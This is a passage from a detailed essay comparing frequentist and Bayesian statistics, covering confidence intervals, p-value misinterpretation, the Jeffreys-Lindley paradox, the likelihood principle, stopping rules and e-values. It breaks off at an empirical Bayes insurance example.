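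In 1933 Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule for choosing between two exact hypotheses depends on the ratio of their likelihoods. In the urn example, every additional red ball raises the ratio in favour of type A, so the best rule is to announce type A when the number of red balls exceeds some threshold. Any rule that detects type A urns more often also mistakes type B urns for type A more often.

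Someone still has to decide which mistake matters more. Neyman gives the example of a test for whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid condemning a harmless additive, so it would test the hypothesis that the additive is harmless. A customer most wants to avoid eating something dangerous, so they would test the hypothesis that it causes cancer. Neyman also warned that a low significance level is not enough. A test at the 0.01 level may have a power of only 0.02 when the hypothesis is wrong by an amount scientists would consider large, and he thought such an experiment was not worth performing.

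Neyman called this approach "inductive behaviour", in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning". It provides rules for adjusting actions to observations, so that people who follow them seldom make the mistakes they most want to avoid. The rules apply even when the same experiment isn't repeated. If scientists test hypotheses about astronomy, traffic and radiation, each at its own significance level, the share of true hypotheses that they reject will be close to the average of those levels.

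Error rates can fail to reflect how strong the evidence is. Under the rule for the urns, 7 red balls and 12 red balls lead to the same announcement, with a significance level of 3.9%. Yet 7 red and 5 white balls are only about 5 times as probable under type A as under type B, whereas 12 red balls are about 26,000 times as probable. According to Sprenger, Fisher thought that scientists testing a hypothesis need to know the state of the evidence, and that nobody can quantify the harm of a wrong conclusion in pure research. That makes Neyman and Pearson's tests better suited to a factory that must accept or reject each batch of goods.

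### Confidence intervals

Neyman applied the same idea to estimating unknown constants. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, he told the practical statistician to perform the experiment, calculate two limits from the results by a fixed formula, and state that the true value lies between them. If the formula gives 99% confidence intervals, such statements will be correct in about 99% of cases, whatever the true values are.

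To construct such a formula, one chooses, for each possible value of the unknown constant, a range of results that has a 99% probability if that value is the true one. The confidence interval is the set of values whose ranges include the observed result. It omits the true value only when the result falls outside that value's range, which happens 1% of the time.

There are usually many ways to choose the ranges, and some give much shorter intervals than others. Neyman considered ten readings that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown length. One 90% interval runs from 1.548 to 2.857 times the average reading. Another runs from the largest reading to 1.26 times that reading. In 100 simulated experiments, both captured the true length about 90% of the time, but the intervals based on the largest reading were far shorter. By my calculation, they are a little over a third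 as long on average.

Suppose a method that is right 99% of the time gives limits of 1 and 2. Asked whether the true value now has a 99% probability of lying between them, Neyman replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative". He compared the statistician to a casino owner, who knows what share of future games the bank will win however the gamblers bet. Once the ball has stopped at number 1, this doesn't help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet. In the same way, knowing how often the method is right doesn't reveal where the true value lies in one case.

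In 1941 Neyman wrote that, given an interval such as 1 to 2, we decide "to behave as if we actually knew" that the true value lies inside it, and that this decision involves no belief about the value. Bowley had wondered in 1934 whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick", because people want to know the chance that the true value is within these particular limits. Neyman also accepted that two competent statisticians could use different 90% methods on the same data and report contradictory intervals of 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. He advised their employer to learn the long-run properties of both methods and choose between them.

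### Two readings and the interval between them

The confidence level of a 50% interval can leave out much of the information in the data. Suppose an instrument's readings are equally likely to fall anywhere within 1/2 of an unknown value, and someone takes two of them. The readings fall on opposite sides of the value half the time, so the interval between them is a 50% confidence interval.

If the readings are more than 0.5 apart, the value must lie between them, because two readings on the same side of it can't be that far apart. If they are only 0.01 apart, the value can be anywhere in a range of length 0.99 around them, and the interval covers a length of only 0.01 within that range. In general, when the readings are a distance d apart and d is less than 0.5, the interval contains the value with frequency d/(1 − d).

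| Distance between the readings | Share of such intervals that capture the value | Length of the range where the value could be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0.5 or less |

A quarter of all pairs of readings are at least 0.5 apart, and these always capture the value. The remaining pairs capture it a third of the time, so the overall rate is 50%. But anyone who has seen that the readings are only 0.01 apart would be foolish to bet at even odds that the interval between them contains the value. The width is also misleading, because the least informative pairs give the narrowest intervals.

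*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) presents the same problem as a rescue. A submersible 10 metres long is lost, two bubbles rise from random points along it, and the rescuers want to find the hatch in the middle. The paper compares several methods of calculating an interval for the hatch's position, all with 50% coverage. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval between them contains the hatch about 5% of the time, while an interval of fixed width around their midpoint contains it about 31% of the time. Neyman's standard favours the method that least often includes positions where the hatch isn't, but when the bubbles are this close, that method's interval also contains the hatch only about 5% of the time.

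Frequentists reply by conditioning on the spread, which means calculating the success rate only among pairs of readings as far apart as the observed pair. Fisher had given the reason in 1935, when he described what he called ancillary statistics, features of the data that provide no information about the unknown value but indicate how precisely the data can estimate it, as sample size does. The distance between the readings is ancillary because its probabilities are the same whatever the unknown value is.

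Among pairs of readings that are a distance d apart, the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere within (1 − d)/2 of the value. An interval that extends (1 − d)/4 to each side of the midpoint therefore contains the value for half of these pairs. It extends about 0.25 to each side when the readings are 0.01 apart, and 0.025 when they are 0.9 apart. A Bayesian with a flat prior would also give the value a probability of 0.5 of being in this interval, but the frequentist calculation doesn't use a prior.

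I think this is a good answer to the example, but it isn't a general method. Some problems have no ancillary statistic, and others have several that lead to different answers. A frequentist also can't condition on everything known about the data, because only one possible data set would then remain, and its interval either captures the value or doesn't. Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid contradictions. The first is to refuse, like Neyman, to give any probability to an interval that has already been calculated. The second is to be a Bayesian and always condition on all the data. Neyman's refusal is consistent, but it is little help to a rescuer who can see that the bubbles are half a metre apart.

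### How people read p-values and confidence intervals

Few researchers interpret these methods as their inventors intended. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including students, doctors, researchers and statisticians.

In 1986 Michael Oakes gave 70 academic psychologists an experimental result with a p-value of 0.01 and six false statements about it, such as that the result gives the probability that there is no difference between the groups. Three of the statements were each accepted by 60% to 86% of the psychologists, and very few psychologists answered all six correctly. When Haller and Krauss put the same statements to 113 people in Germany in 2002, every psychology student made at least one mistake, as did about 90% of research psychologists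 and 80% of those who taught methodology.

Rink Hoekstra and colleagues did something similar for confidence intervals in 2014. Nearly 600 Dutch students and researchers read that a fictional professor had found a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then judged six statements that Hoekstra's team considered false. Only about 2% rejected all six, and respondents accepted three on average, as *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* reports. People with more statistical experience did no better. Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, published data from a similar survey in China, in which about 90% of 362 participants accepted at least one false statement about an interval. In a later Chinese survey of 1,479 people, the share was between 91% and 94%.

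Some of these scores probably exaggerate the confusion. One of the false statements in Hoekstra's survey was that we can be "95% confident" that the average lies inside the reported interval, which is close to what many textbooks teach. Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich argued that respondents might have understood the statements in a correct sense. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied that the data contain no sign of this, and that the proposed readings only restate the definition of a confidence interval and give no information about where the average lies.

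García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, repeated the survey in Spain with two extra statements that they considered true. Roughly 50% to 80% of first-year students accepted each false statement. But one of the added statements assigned a probability of 0.95 to the claim that the average lay inside the professor's interval, which Lytsy and colleagues say frequentist theory does not support. Their review also found a survey of Greek doctors whose answer key assigned a 95% likelihood to one observed interval. Because the people who write the tests disagree about the answers, the exact scores don't mean much. Still, many people clearly treat a probability of data, or a success rate of a method, as the probability of a claim.

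Confidence intervals seem to prevent some errors. In one comparison among Australian students, 39% of those who saw a non-significant test result concluded that there was no effect, against 13% of those who saw a confidence interval. Unlike a verdict of "not significant", an interval shows which other values fit the data.

### Severe testing

Deborah Mayo wants to keep error rates but use them to judge evidence, unlike Neyman in his theory of inductive behaviour. On her account, data support a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false. Severity is a probability of data, calculated for a particular claim and result.

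Sprenger discusses an example by the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Stephen Ziliak that shows why this is useful. Pill A makes people lose 10 pounds on average, with a standard error of 5. Pill B makes them lose 3 pounds, with a standard error of 1. Pill B has the smaller p-value, because its effect is three standard errors from zero and pill A's is only two, but someone who wants to lose weight would probably choose pill A. To calculate the severity for "the pill takes off more than 5 pounds", suppose that the true loss is exactly 5 pounds, and find the probability of a smaller average loss than the one observed:

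| Claim about the average loss | Severity for pill A | Severity for pill B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 pounds | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| More than 2 pounds | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| More than 5 pounds | 0.84 | 0.02 |

Pill B's trial is excellent evidence that the pill has some effect, but very poor evidence that the effect is large. A single p-value doesn't distinguish between these claims.

A claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. In another of Sprenger's examples, a test for HIV is right 99% of the time, and 1 person in 10,000 has the virus. If a blood donor tests positive, the claim that this donor is infected has passed a test that would have contradicted it 99% of the time if it were false. Yet only about 1% of people who test positive are infected. The philosopher and economist Aris Spanos, who has worked with Mayo, replies that frequentist hypotheses describe the process that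 generates the data, whereas one donor's infection is an event within such a process. A frequentist can therefore use the infection rate for donors. But this reply implies that a severe test isn't enough when people know how often such claims are true, and it doesn't settle how a scientist should treat a hypothesis of a kind that usually turns out to be false.

### Confidence distributions

Some frequentists have returned to Fisher's fiducial distribution and given it Neyman's interpretation. In *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2002), Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort recommend that, instead of a single interval, researchers report a confidence distribution, a curve from which a reader can take the limits of a confidence interval at any level.

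For the component that lasted 10 hours, the curve is e^(−10/ψ), the same formula as in the fiducial argument. It equals 0.05 at 3.3 hours and 0.95 at about 195 hours, so a 90% confidence interval for the average life runs from 3.3 to 195 hours. At 10 hours it equals 0.37, which is also the p-value for testing the hypothesis that the average is at most 10 hours. Fisher would have called 0.37 the probability of that hypothesis. Schweder and Hjort call it the confidence that the data allow in the hypothesis, and justify it by how often intervals made this way contain the true value.

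One proposed frequentist substitute for Bayesian updating combines an earlier study with new data by converting the study's confidence distribution into a likelihood and multiplying it by the likelihood of the new data. The confidence distribution alone is not enough, because experiments with different likelihoods can produce the same distribution. Researchers who want others to build on their results must therefore also report how the data arose.

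Unlike a probability distribution, a confidence distribution can add up to less than 1. Economists once estimated how much weight an index of monetary conditions in Norway should give to interest rates relative to the exchange rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from zero to infinity. Since the weight could not be negative, it was already known to lie in that range, and 95% seems absurdly low. Schweder and Hjort accept the result and point out that the confidence for this weight adds up to only 0.937. They advise making a narrower statement with less confidence, since no informative statement about the weight can have more than 93.7% confidence with these data.

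## Cases where the two approaches disagree about the same data

Frequentists and Bayesians often calculate the same numbers and disagree only about what they mean. When measurements follow a bell curve with an unknown average and a known width, Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys would all have reported the same 95% interval for that average. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, shows that they would disagree when testing whether the average equals an exact value, such as zero. Suppose ten measurements have an average 2.3 standard errors from zero. Fisher would report a p-value of 0.021. Jeffreys would start with even odds that the true average is zero and a conventional prior for its size if it is not, and report a probability of 0.28 that it is zero. Neyman, having chosen a 5% test in advance, would reject the hypothesis that it is zero and report an error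 rate of 5%.

Statisticians call the hypothesis under test the null hypothesis, or the null. It usually states that some effect is exactly zero.

### A p-value of 0.05 and a probability of 0.29

Many people misread p = 0.05 as a 5% chance that the null is true. In 2001 Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger calculated how large that chance must be under fairly general assumptions. If the null is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If there is a real effect, small p-values are more common. One simple way to describe this is a curve of the form ξ × p^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and a lower ξ piles the p-values up closer to 0. To be as generous as possible to the real effect, one can choose the ξ that makes the observed p-value most probable, which is −1/ln p. When p is below about 0.37, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is then at least

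−e × p × ln p.

For p = 0.05 this equals 0.407. With even prior odds, the null therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.407/1.407, or 0.289.

| p-value | Bayes factor against the null, at most | Probability of the null, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.289 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.111 |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 53 | 0.018 |

The minimum probability of the null depends on the even prior odds and on the assumed shape of the curve. If every real effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the probability of the null at p = 0.05 would be 0.23, below that minimum. In Berger's own simulations of tests on normally distributed data, when half the nulls are true, at least 22% of those with a p-value near 0.05 are true, and typically more than half are. If 90% of nulls are true, as Sterne and Davey Smith estimated for epidemiology in 2001, at least 72% of those with a p-value near 0.05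 are true.

Suppose scientists run 10,000 tests. The null hypothesis is true in half of them, and in the other half the test has an 80% chance of giving a significant result, meaning a p-value below 0.05. About 250 true nulls and 4,000 false ones will give significant results, so about 6% of these are false positives. But about 50 true nulls and 136 false ones will give p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, and 27% of those results are false positives. A p-value just below 0.05 is therefore much weaker evidence against the null than a typical significant result.

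In a comment printed with Berger's paper, Mayo replied that a frequentist has no reason to accept the starting probability of one half. Her example was a study that found more breast cancer among women on hormone replacement therapy, with a p-value she took to be 0.02. A prior taken from a pool of similar claims would depend on whether the pool held all treatments, all hormonal drugs or only treatments for women. Mayo called using such a prior "innocence by association", because the harmlessness of unrelated treatments would count in the therapy's favor. She added that anyone who treats a result at the 0.05 level as little or no evidence will often miss real risks.

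George Casella and Roger Berger also objected to the even odds, arguing that researchers usually run an experiment because they expect to disprove the null, so few would give it a probability of one half. The conflict also largely disappears if the question is whether the effect is positive or negative. With an estimate 1.96 standard errors above zero and a wide, smooth prior, the probability that the true effect is zero or less is 0.025, the same as the one-sided p-value.

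So the figure of 0.29 applies to people who think the effect may well be exactly zero, or too close to zero for the study to tell the difference. That opinion is sensible for some claims and odd for others. But Mayo's reply does not justify reading p = 0.05 as a 5% chance of being wrong. That reading is badly wrong in the simulations, which count mistakes over repeated use as Neyman recommended.

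### Ten thousand observations

With a large sample, the two approaches can reach opposite conclusions. Jeffreys noticed this in 1939, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. Suppose that single observations vary around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the null puts the average at zero. The alternative gives the average a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If n observations have an average z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of the null is

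√(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

With 10,000 observations, z = 1.96 and τ = 1, the first part of the Bayes factor is about 100 and the second about 0.147, so the Bayes factor is 14.7 in favor of the null. Someone who began with even odds would give the null a probability of 0.94. The two-sided p-value is 0.05, so a frequentist using the usual threshold rejects the null.

One cause is the width of the prior. The observed average is only 0.0196, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.04. The alternative gave more than 98% of its probability to averages outside that interval, so it predicted the data badly, although a few of the values it allows fit them very well. A narrower prior reverses the result:

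| Standard deviation of the prior, τ | Bayes factor for the null |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 147 |

Lovric proves in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) that such a reversal exists for every result that is significant at the 5% level in this model, and that it doesn't require huge samples. With 50 observations and a sample mean 2 standard errors from zero, a Bayesian with τ = 0.8 finds slight evidence against the null (a Bayes factor of 0.83), while one with τ = 1.5 finds slight evidence for it (1.47). The default prior in two popular statistics programs gives almost exactly 1. Lovric concludes that Bayes factors for exact nulls may be a poor standard measure of evidence.

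A Bayesian can answer that the width of the prior is part of the hypothesis. A theory that predicts large effects should lose credibility when the effect turns out to be tiny, and the Bayes factor applies that penalty automatically. This defence is good when scientists have a reason for the width, but poor when they took it from a program's default settings, because more data do not remove the width's influence on the Bayes factor. In a large sample, a prior ten times as wide makes the Bayes factor for the null ten times as large.

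The disagreement also comes from giving the exact null its own probability. If we drop it and keep only the bell-shaped prior with τ = 1, the same 10,000 observations give a probability of 0.975 that the average is above zero. José-Miguel Bernardo, who developed reference priors, therefore blames the separate probability on the null. He objects that the method will accept the null when the true value is small but not zero. For example, if the true average were 0.0196, the Bayes factor with τ = 1 would favour the null in about 86% of samples of 10,000.

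The disagreement also comes from the frequentist's fixed threshold. In this example, the Bayes factor favors neither hypothesis when the result is about 3.03 standard errors from the null value, where the p-value is 0.0024, and this distance increases with the sample size. Luis Pericchi, in another comment on Berger's paper, gives an example without a wide prior. The true mean is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and 25 observations have an average of 0.33. The usual one-sided 5% test rejects 0, even though 0.33 is closer to 0 than to 1 and the data are about 70 times as probable if the true mean is 0 as if it is 1.

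Frequentists need not defend that 5% test. Under Neyman and Pearson's theory, people should weigh both kinds of error, and it makes no sense to allow a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0 when the chance of wrongly accepting it is about 0.04%. Lindley himself granted that the theory does not justify keeping the same significance level at every sample size.

*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) argues that the paradox rests on an impossible assumption, since z cannot stay at 1.96 as the sample grows if the null is false. With a true average of 0.0196, a million observations would give a z of about 20, and both approaches would reject the null. The argument explains why more data would settle the matter, but it doesn't help someone who has 10,000 observations and must report a result now.

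### How particle physicists handle it

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) explains why physicists can't dismiss the paradox, as many statisticians do, on the grounds that no effect is ever exactly zero. Physicists seriously believe that the photon may have no mass, and they expect the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, to survive as the correct limit of whatever replaces it. Their null hypotheses are therefore very narrow. The paradox arises because their measurement uncertainty is wider than the null, and the range of effects that a new force might produce is far wider still.

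Physicists nevertheless report p-values, which they convert into a number of standard deviations, or "sigma". On 4 July 2012 two teams at the CERN laboratory announced a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson, at about 5 sigma, the customary standard for a discovery. This corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. At 5 sigma the data are about 270,000 times as probable under the best-fitting alternative as under the null, so the prior would have to be about 270,000 times as wide as the measurement error before a Bayes factor favoured the null. At 4 sigma the prior would have to be only about 3,000 times as wide, and Cousins says that some particle searches do reach that ratio.

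Physicists also publish the measured size of the effect with confidence intervals, so readers can see whether a significant effect is tiny. When they compare two exact hypotheses, such as two possible spins for the new particle, they look at a p-value for each. In Pericchi's example, they would doubt both 0 and 1, because an average of 0.33 is surprising under either.

These habits make a reversal rare, but the 5-sigma rule is still a fixed threshold. Cousins calls the situation "rather unsatisfactory". He also notes that Bayesians have not agreed on a replacement, since Berger and Bernardo recommend fundamentally different tests. James predicted in 2003 that no physicist would use Berger's Bayesian test of an exact null more than once.

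### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times, gets nine heads and three tails, and tests the null hypothesis that the coin is fair against the alternative that it favours heads. If they planned to toss it 12 times, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads in 12 tosses, which is 299/4096, or 0.073. If they planned to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the probability of needing at least 12 tosses. This equals the probability of two tails or fewer in the first 11, which is 67/2048, or 0.033. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not the first.

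A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, nine heads and three tails have probability 220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the plan to toss 12 times and 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 under the plan to stop at the third tail. The 220 and the 55 count the possible orders of the tosses and cancel in Bayes' theorem. With a flat prior, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.954.

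This is an example of the likelihood principle, which holds that two results support the same conclusions about an unknown quantity if the ratio of their likelihoods is the same for every value of that quantity. A p-value violates the principle because it includes the probability of results that did not occur, and the experimenter's plan determines which results those are. Jeffreys complained that a true hypothesis may be rejected because "it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". Bayesian methods can violate the principle too, since Jeffreys's rule for choosing a prior also depends on the plan.

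In 1962, Allan Birnbaum published a surprising argument for the likelihood principle that starts from two ideas most frequentists accept. The conditionality principle says that when chance determines which experiment is run, scientists should judge the result by the experiment they actually ran. For example, if a laboratory tests 10 samples on days when an employee is ill and 20 on other days, scientists should judge each result by the number of samples tested that day, not by an average over both kinds of day. The sufficiency principle says that if a summary keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, then two results with the same summary support the same conclusion.

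Suppose we draw a card to decide which plan to follow for the coin. If it is red, we toss 12 times, and if it is black, we toss until the third tail. The result "red card, nine heads in 12 tosses" is always four times as probable as "black card, third tail on toss 12", whatever the coin's bias, so a summary that merges the two results loses no information about the bias. By the sufficiency principle, they therefore support the same conclusion. By the conditionality principle, once we know the card's colour, we should draw the same conclusion as if we had followed that plan without drawing a card. So the two results must support the same conclusion even if nobody drew a card, which is the likelihood principle applied to this case.

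Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that the proof uses two incompatible calculations. In the experiment with the card, the merged result has a p-value of 0.053, the average of 0.073 and 0.033. Under sufficiency, the two results are equivalent only in the sense that both get 0.053. Under conditionality, the frequentist must instead report 0.073 or 0.033, depending on which plan was followed. A frequentist can therefore follow both principles without treating 0.073 and 0.033 as the same.

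Statisticians disagreed about Mayo's criticism of Birnbaum's argument for the strong likelihood principle. One *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) argued that she had replaced Birnbaum's conditionality principle with a different one that David Cox had proposed. A second reply with the same title said that most of her criticisms dated from the 1970s and 1980s. A third accepted her reasoning, but noted that Bayesians get a form of the likelihood principle from conditional probability anyway.

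The disagreement seems to depend on how one reads conditionality. Birnbaum treated it as a statement that the evidence is the same with and without the card, and if that is right, his proof is hard to reject. Mayo treats it as an instruction about which calculation to perform, which doesn't establish the equality Birnbaum needs. Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle because it gave no control over how often people would be misled.

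The principle also rules out less than its critics sometimes suggest. Mayo points out that it applies only once people have accepted a model, so it doesn't prevent anyone from checking one. James, however, regards it as forbidding the chi-square test, which physicists constantly use to check whether a model fits.

### Stopping when the data look good

The frequentist case for counting the stopping rule is strongest when the experimenter stops because of the result. Suppose the true effect is zero and a researcher tests it repeatedly as the data arrive, stopping as soon as the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero. The chance of a false alarm is about 8% with two equally spaced looks at the data, about 14% with five, and 100% with no limit on the number of looks. In Mayo's example, the researcher stops at 169 observations. A reader who ignores the stopping rule would see an ordinary p-value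 of 0.05, although the procedure was certain to produce one.

A Bayesian is harder to mislead this way if the prior gives the null a separate probability. With 169 observations, τ = 1 and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor then favours the null by about 1.9 to 1. If an exact null is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues. Bayes' theorem alone does not give this protection. A Bayesian with a flat prior and no special probability for zero will conclude, every time this procedure stops on the positive side, that the effect is positive with probability 0.975.

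In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Frank Harrell argues for unlimited looks at the data in clinical trials. Harrell says the posterior at an early look is as valid as the one at the end, and later data only make it obsolete. In Harrell's simulations, a frequentist design that adjusts for repeated looks needed more than twice as many patients on average as a Bayesian one. Harrell says the error rates are correct if the analyst's prior matches the reviewer's, but a regulator who thinks most new drugs fail may not share the analyst's prior.

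E-values let frequentists stop collecting data at any time without invalidating the test. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. One can think of it as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and, before each toss of a coin, bets half of the current total on heads at even odds. Each head multiplies the money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average stays at 1 dollar, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A researcher who rejects the null only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the reason for stopping.

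A gambler who starts with a dollar and bets half her money on heads at even odds before each toss has 1.5^9 × 0.5^3, or about 4.80 dollars, after nine heads and three tails. The result is the same whether the plan was to stop after twelve tosses or at the third tail. It is also the Bayes factor for a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads against a fair one. A Bayesian can multiply it by prior odds, and a frequentist can use it as an e-value without a prior. But the e-value test is more cautious. Rejecting the null at the 5% level takes an e-value of 20, whereas a frequentist who had fixed the plan to stop at the third tail could have rejected it with these data. The gambler must also choose each bet before seeing the toss, and a bad choice makes the test less likely to detect a biased coin.

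Not everyone accepts that Bayesians can ignore stopping rules. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, imagine two investigators who measure the same treatment. Investigator A always takes ten measurements. Investigator B will stop after five if their average exceeds 1. The first five average 0.77, so B continues, and both end up with the same ten measurements, averaging 0.88.

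A frequentist in B's position may correct the estimate upwards to about 1.2, because the average in trials that continue past such a check tends to be too low. If both investigators are Bayesians with the same prior for the effect, and treat the threshold as unrelated to it, both estimate 0.89. But B may think that people choose thresholds with some idea of how well the treatment works. Kristensen and Parner give B a prior in which the threshold is usually about half a unit below the true effect. Under this prior, the trial's continuation suggests that the threshold was above 0.77 and the effect is therefore above about 1.27, which raises B's estimate to 1.62. The true effect in this simulated example was 2.

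The result depends on a strong assumption about thresholds. It also treats B's threshold as uncertain, though B set it. If B uses the actual threshold of 1, the same prior puts the effect near 1.5 whatever the trial did at the halfway point, and the decision to continue adds no information. The example shows that the design of a trial can itself be evidence, and that a Bayesian who ignores the design is assuming that the designers knew nothing useful. It doesn't refute the likelihood principle.

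### Tests that both sides could report

Berger proposed a test for which frequentists and Bayesians report the same error probability. Suppose a single reading comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean either −1 or 1, and the null hypothesis is that the mean is −1. A standard 5% test rejects the null when the reading is above 0.645, and reports the same 5% error rate whether the reading is just above 0.645 or is 4. Berger's test instead rejects the null whenever the reading is above 0, and calculates the error rate only among readings with equally strong evidence, which here are those at the same distance from 0 on either side.

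If the null value of −1 is true, about 22% of the readings that lie 0.645 from 0 are positive. A researcher who gets a reading of 0.645 therefore rejects −1 and reports an error rate of 22%. For a reading of 4, the reported rate is about 0.03%. These rates are frequencies over repeated experiments. A Bayesian who starts with even odds gets the same numbers, 0.22 and 0.0003, as the probabilities that the null is true. The numbers don't depend on the stopping rule, so researchers can look at the data after every patient.

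Commentators doubted that Berger's proposal was a compromise. Nancy Reid thought it amounted to Fisher conceding that Jeffreys was right. Mayo objected that frequentists want a test to keep false alarms rare, and that a procedure fails to do this if it rejects a hypothesis while reporting a 22% error rate. Berger answered that the calculation uses only the probabilities of data, so a frequentist could adopt it without mentioning Bayes.

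That answer is fair for two exact hypotheses. When the alternative covers a range of effects, the frequentist needs a weighting over that range to calculate the test, which amounts to a prior. Berger also acknowledged that the agreement works well only with equal prior probabilities, and that attempts to extend it to more than two hypotheses had failed. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.9 for the null would, after a reading of 0.645, give it a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.22.

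## Checking probabilities of single claims against frequencies

Neyman's main complaint about the probability of a fixed claim was that it predicts no frequency. Someone who gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a cigarette started a particular house fire cannot watch that fire happen a hundred times. But similar fires have happened, and the same person may have given probabilities to many other claims, so some frequencies can be counted.

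### True hypotheses among similar ones

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, each claiming that a treatment has an effect, and 100 are true. Their tests have a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, so they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. They also get positive results for 45 of the 900 treatments that do nothing. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are correct, or 64%. A frequentist can accept this figure as an ordinary proportion.

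Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, gives the general formula. If a share π0 of the null hypotheses are true, the threshold is α and the power is β, then the share of positive results that are wrong is

π0 × α / [π0 × α + (1 − π0) × β].

In the example, the share of positive results that are wrong is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.08) = 0.36. Low power raises this share. When half the nulls are true and the power is 50%, about 9% of positive results are wrong, almost twice the 5% threshold. In studies that scan the genome for links to a disease, as few as 1 in 100,000 of the links tested may be real. With 50% power and a 5% threshold, only about 1 positive result in 10,000 would then be correct. Lowering the threshold to 5 in 10 million would give ten correct results for each wrong one.

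The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in the 1930s that the probability of a hypothesis is a frequency, the share of true hypotheses in a class of similar ones. He admitted that this number belongs to the class, and that people who apply it to one member are placing a bet. He called the meaning of a single-case probability "fictitious" because it is transferred from the class.

Karl Popper argued against treating a theory's probability as a frequency in his 1934 book on the logic of science. If the probability were the share of the theory's predictions that come true, a theory that failed half its tests would have a probability of 1/2, although the tests had refuted it. If it were the share of true theories in some collection, people would need to know which theories in the collection were true, and Popper thought scientists can refute a theory but never establish that one is true.

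Popper's first point is correct, but his second is too strong for modest claims. Scientists can estimate how many of the 1,000 hypotheses are true without knowing which ones are. If t is the true share, the expected share of positive results is 0.05 × (1 − t) + 0.8 × t. Scientists who see 12.5% positive results can solve for t and get 0.1. But they need many tests of known power, and no such collection exists for theories like general relativity.

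The harder question is which hypotheses count as similar. Say that the 1,000 hypotheses came from two laboratories:

| | Tested | True | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 400 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Laboratory 2 | 600 | 20 | 16 | 29 | 36% |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A positive result from laboratory 2 has a "probability" of 0.64 or 0.36, depending on the group in which we count it. This is the reference class problem. Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That is sensible, but narrow classes contain few cases, and the narrowest contains only the claim itself, so the frequency is again 0 or 1. The advice also doesn't settle which class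 to use when we have good figures for fires in smokers' houses and for fires that start in sofas, but none for sofa fires in smokers' houses.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some people doubt whether unique events can have probabilities, while others reply that all events are unique in some way and that the answer depends on how one defines the reference class. Bayesians also have to choose a reference class whenever they base a prior on past cases. They can combine the frequencies from several classes, but they still have to judge how much weight to give each one.

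### Learning the prior from the data

Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), found that a statistician can sometimes get the benefit of a prior without knowing what it is. For example, in one year, 7,840 of a European car insurer's 9,461 customers made no claims, 1,317 made one and 239 made two. The insurer wants to know how many claims to expect from a customer who made none, and zero is clearly too low.

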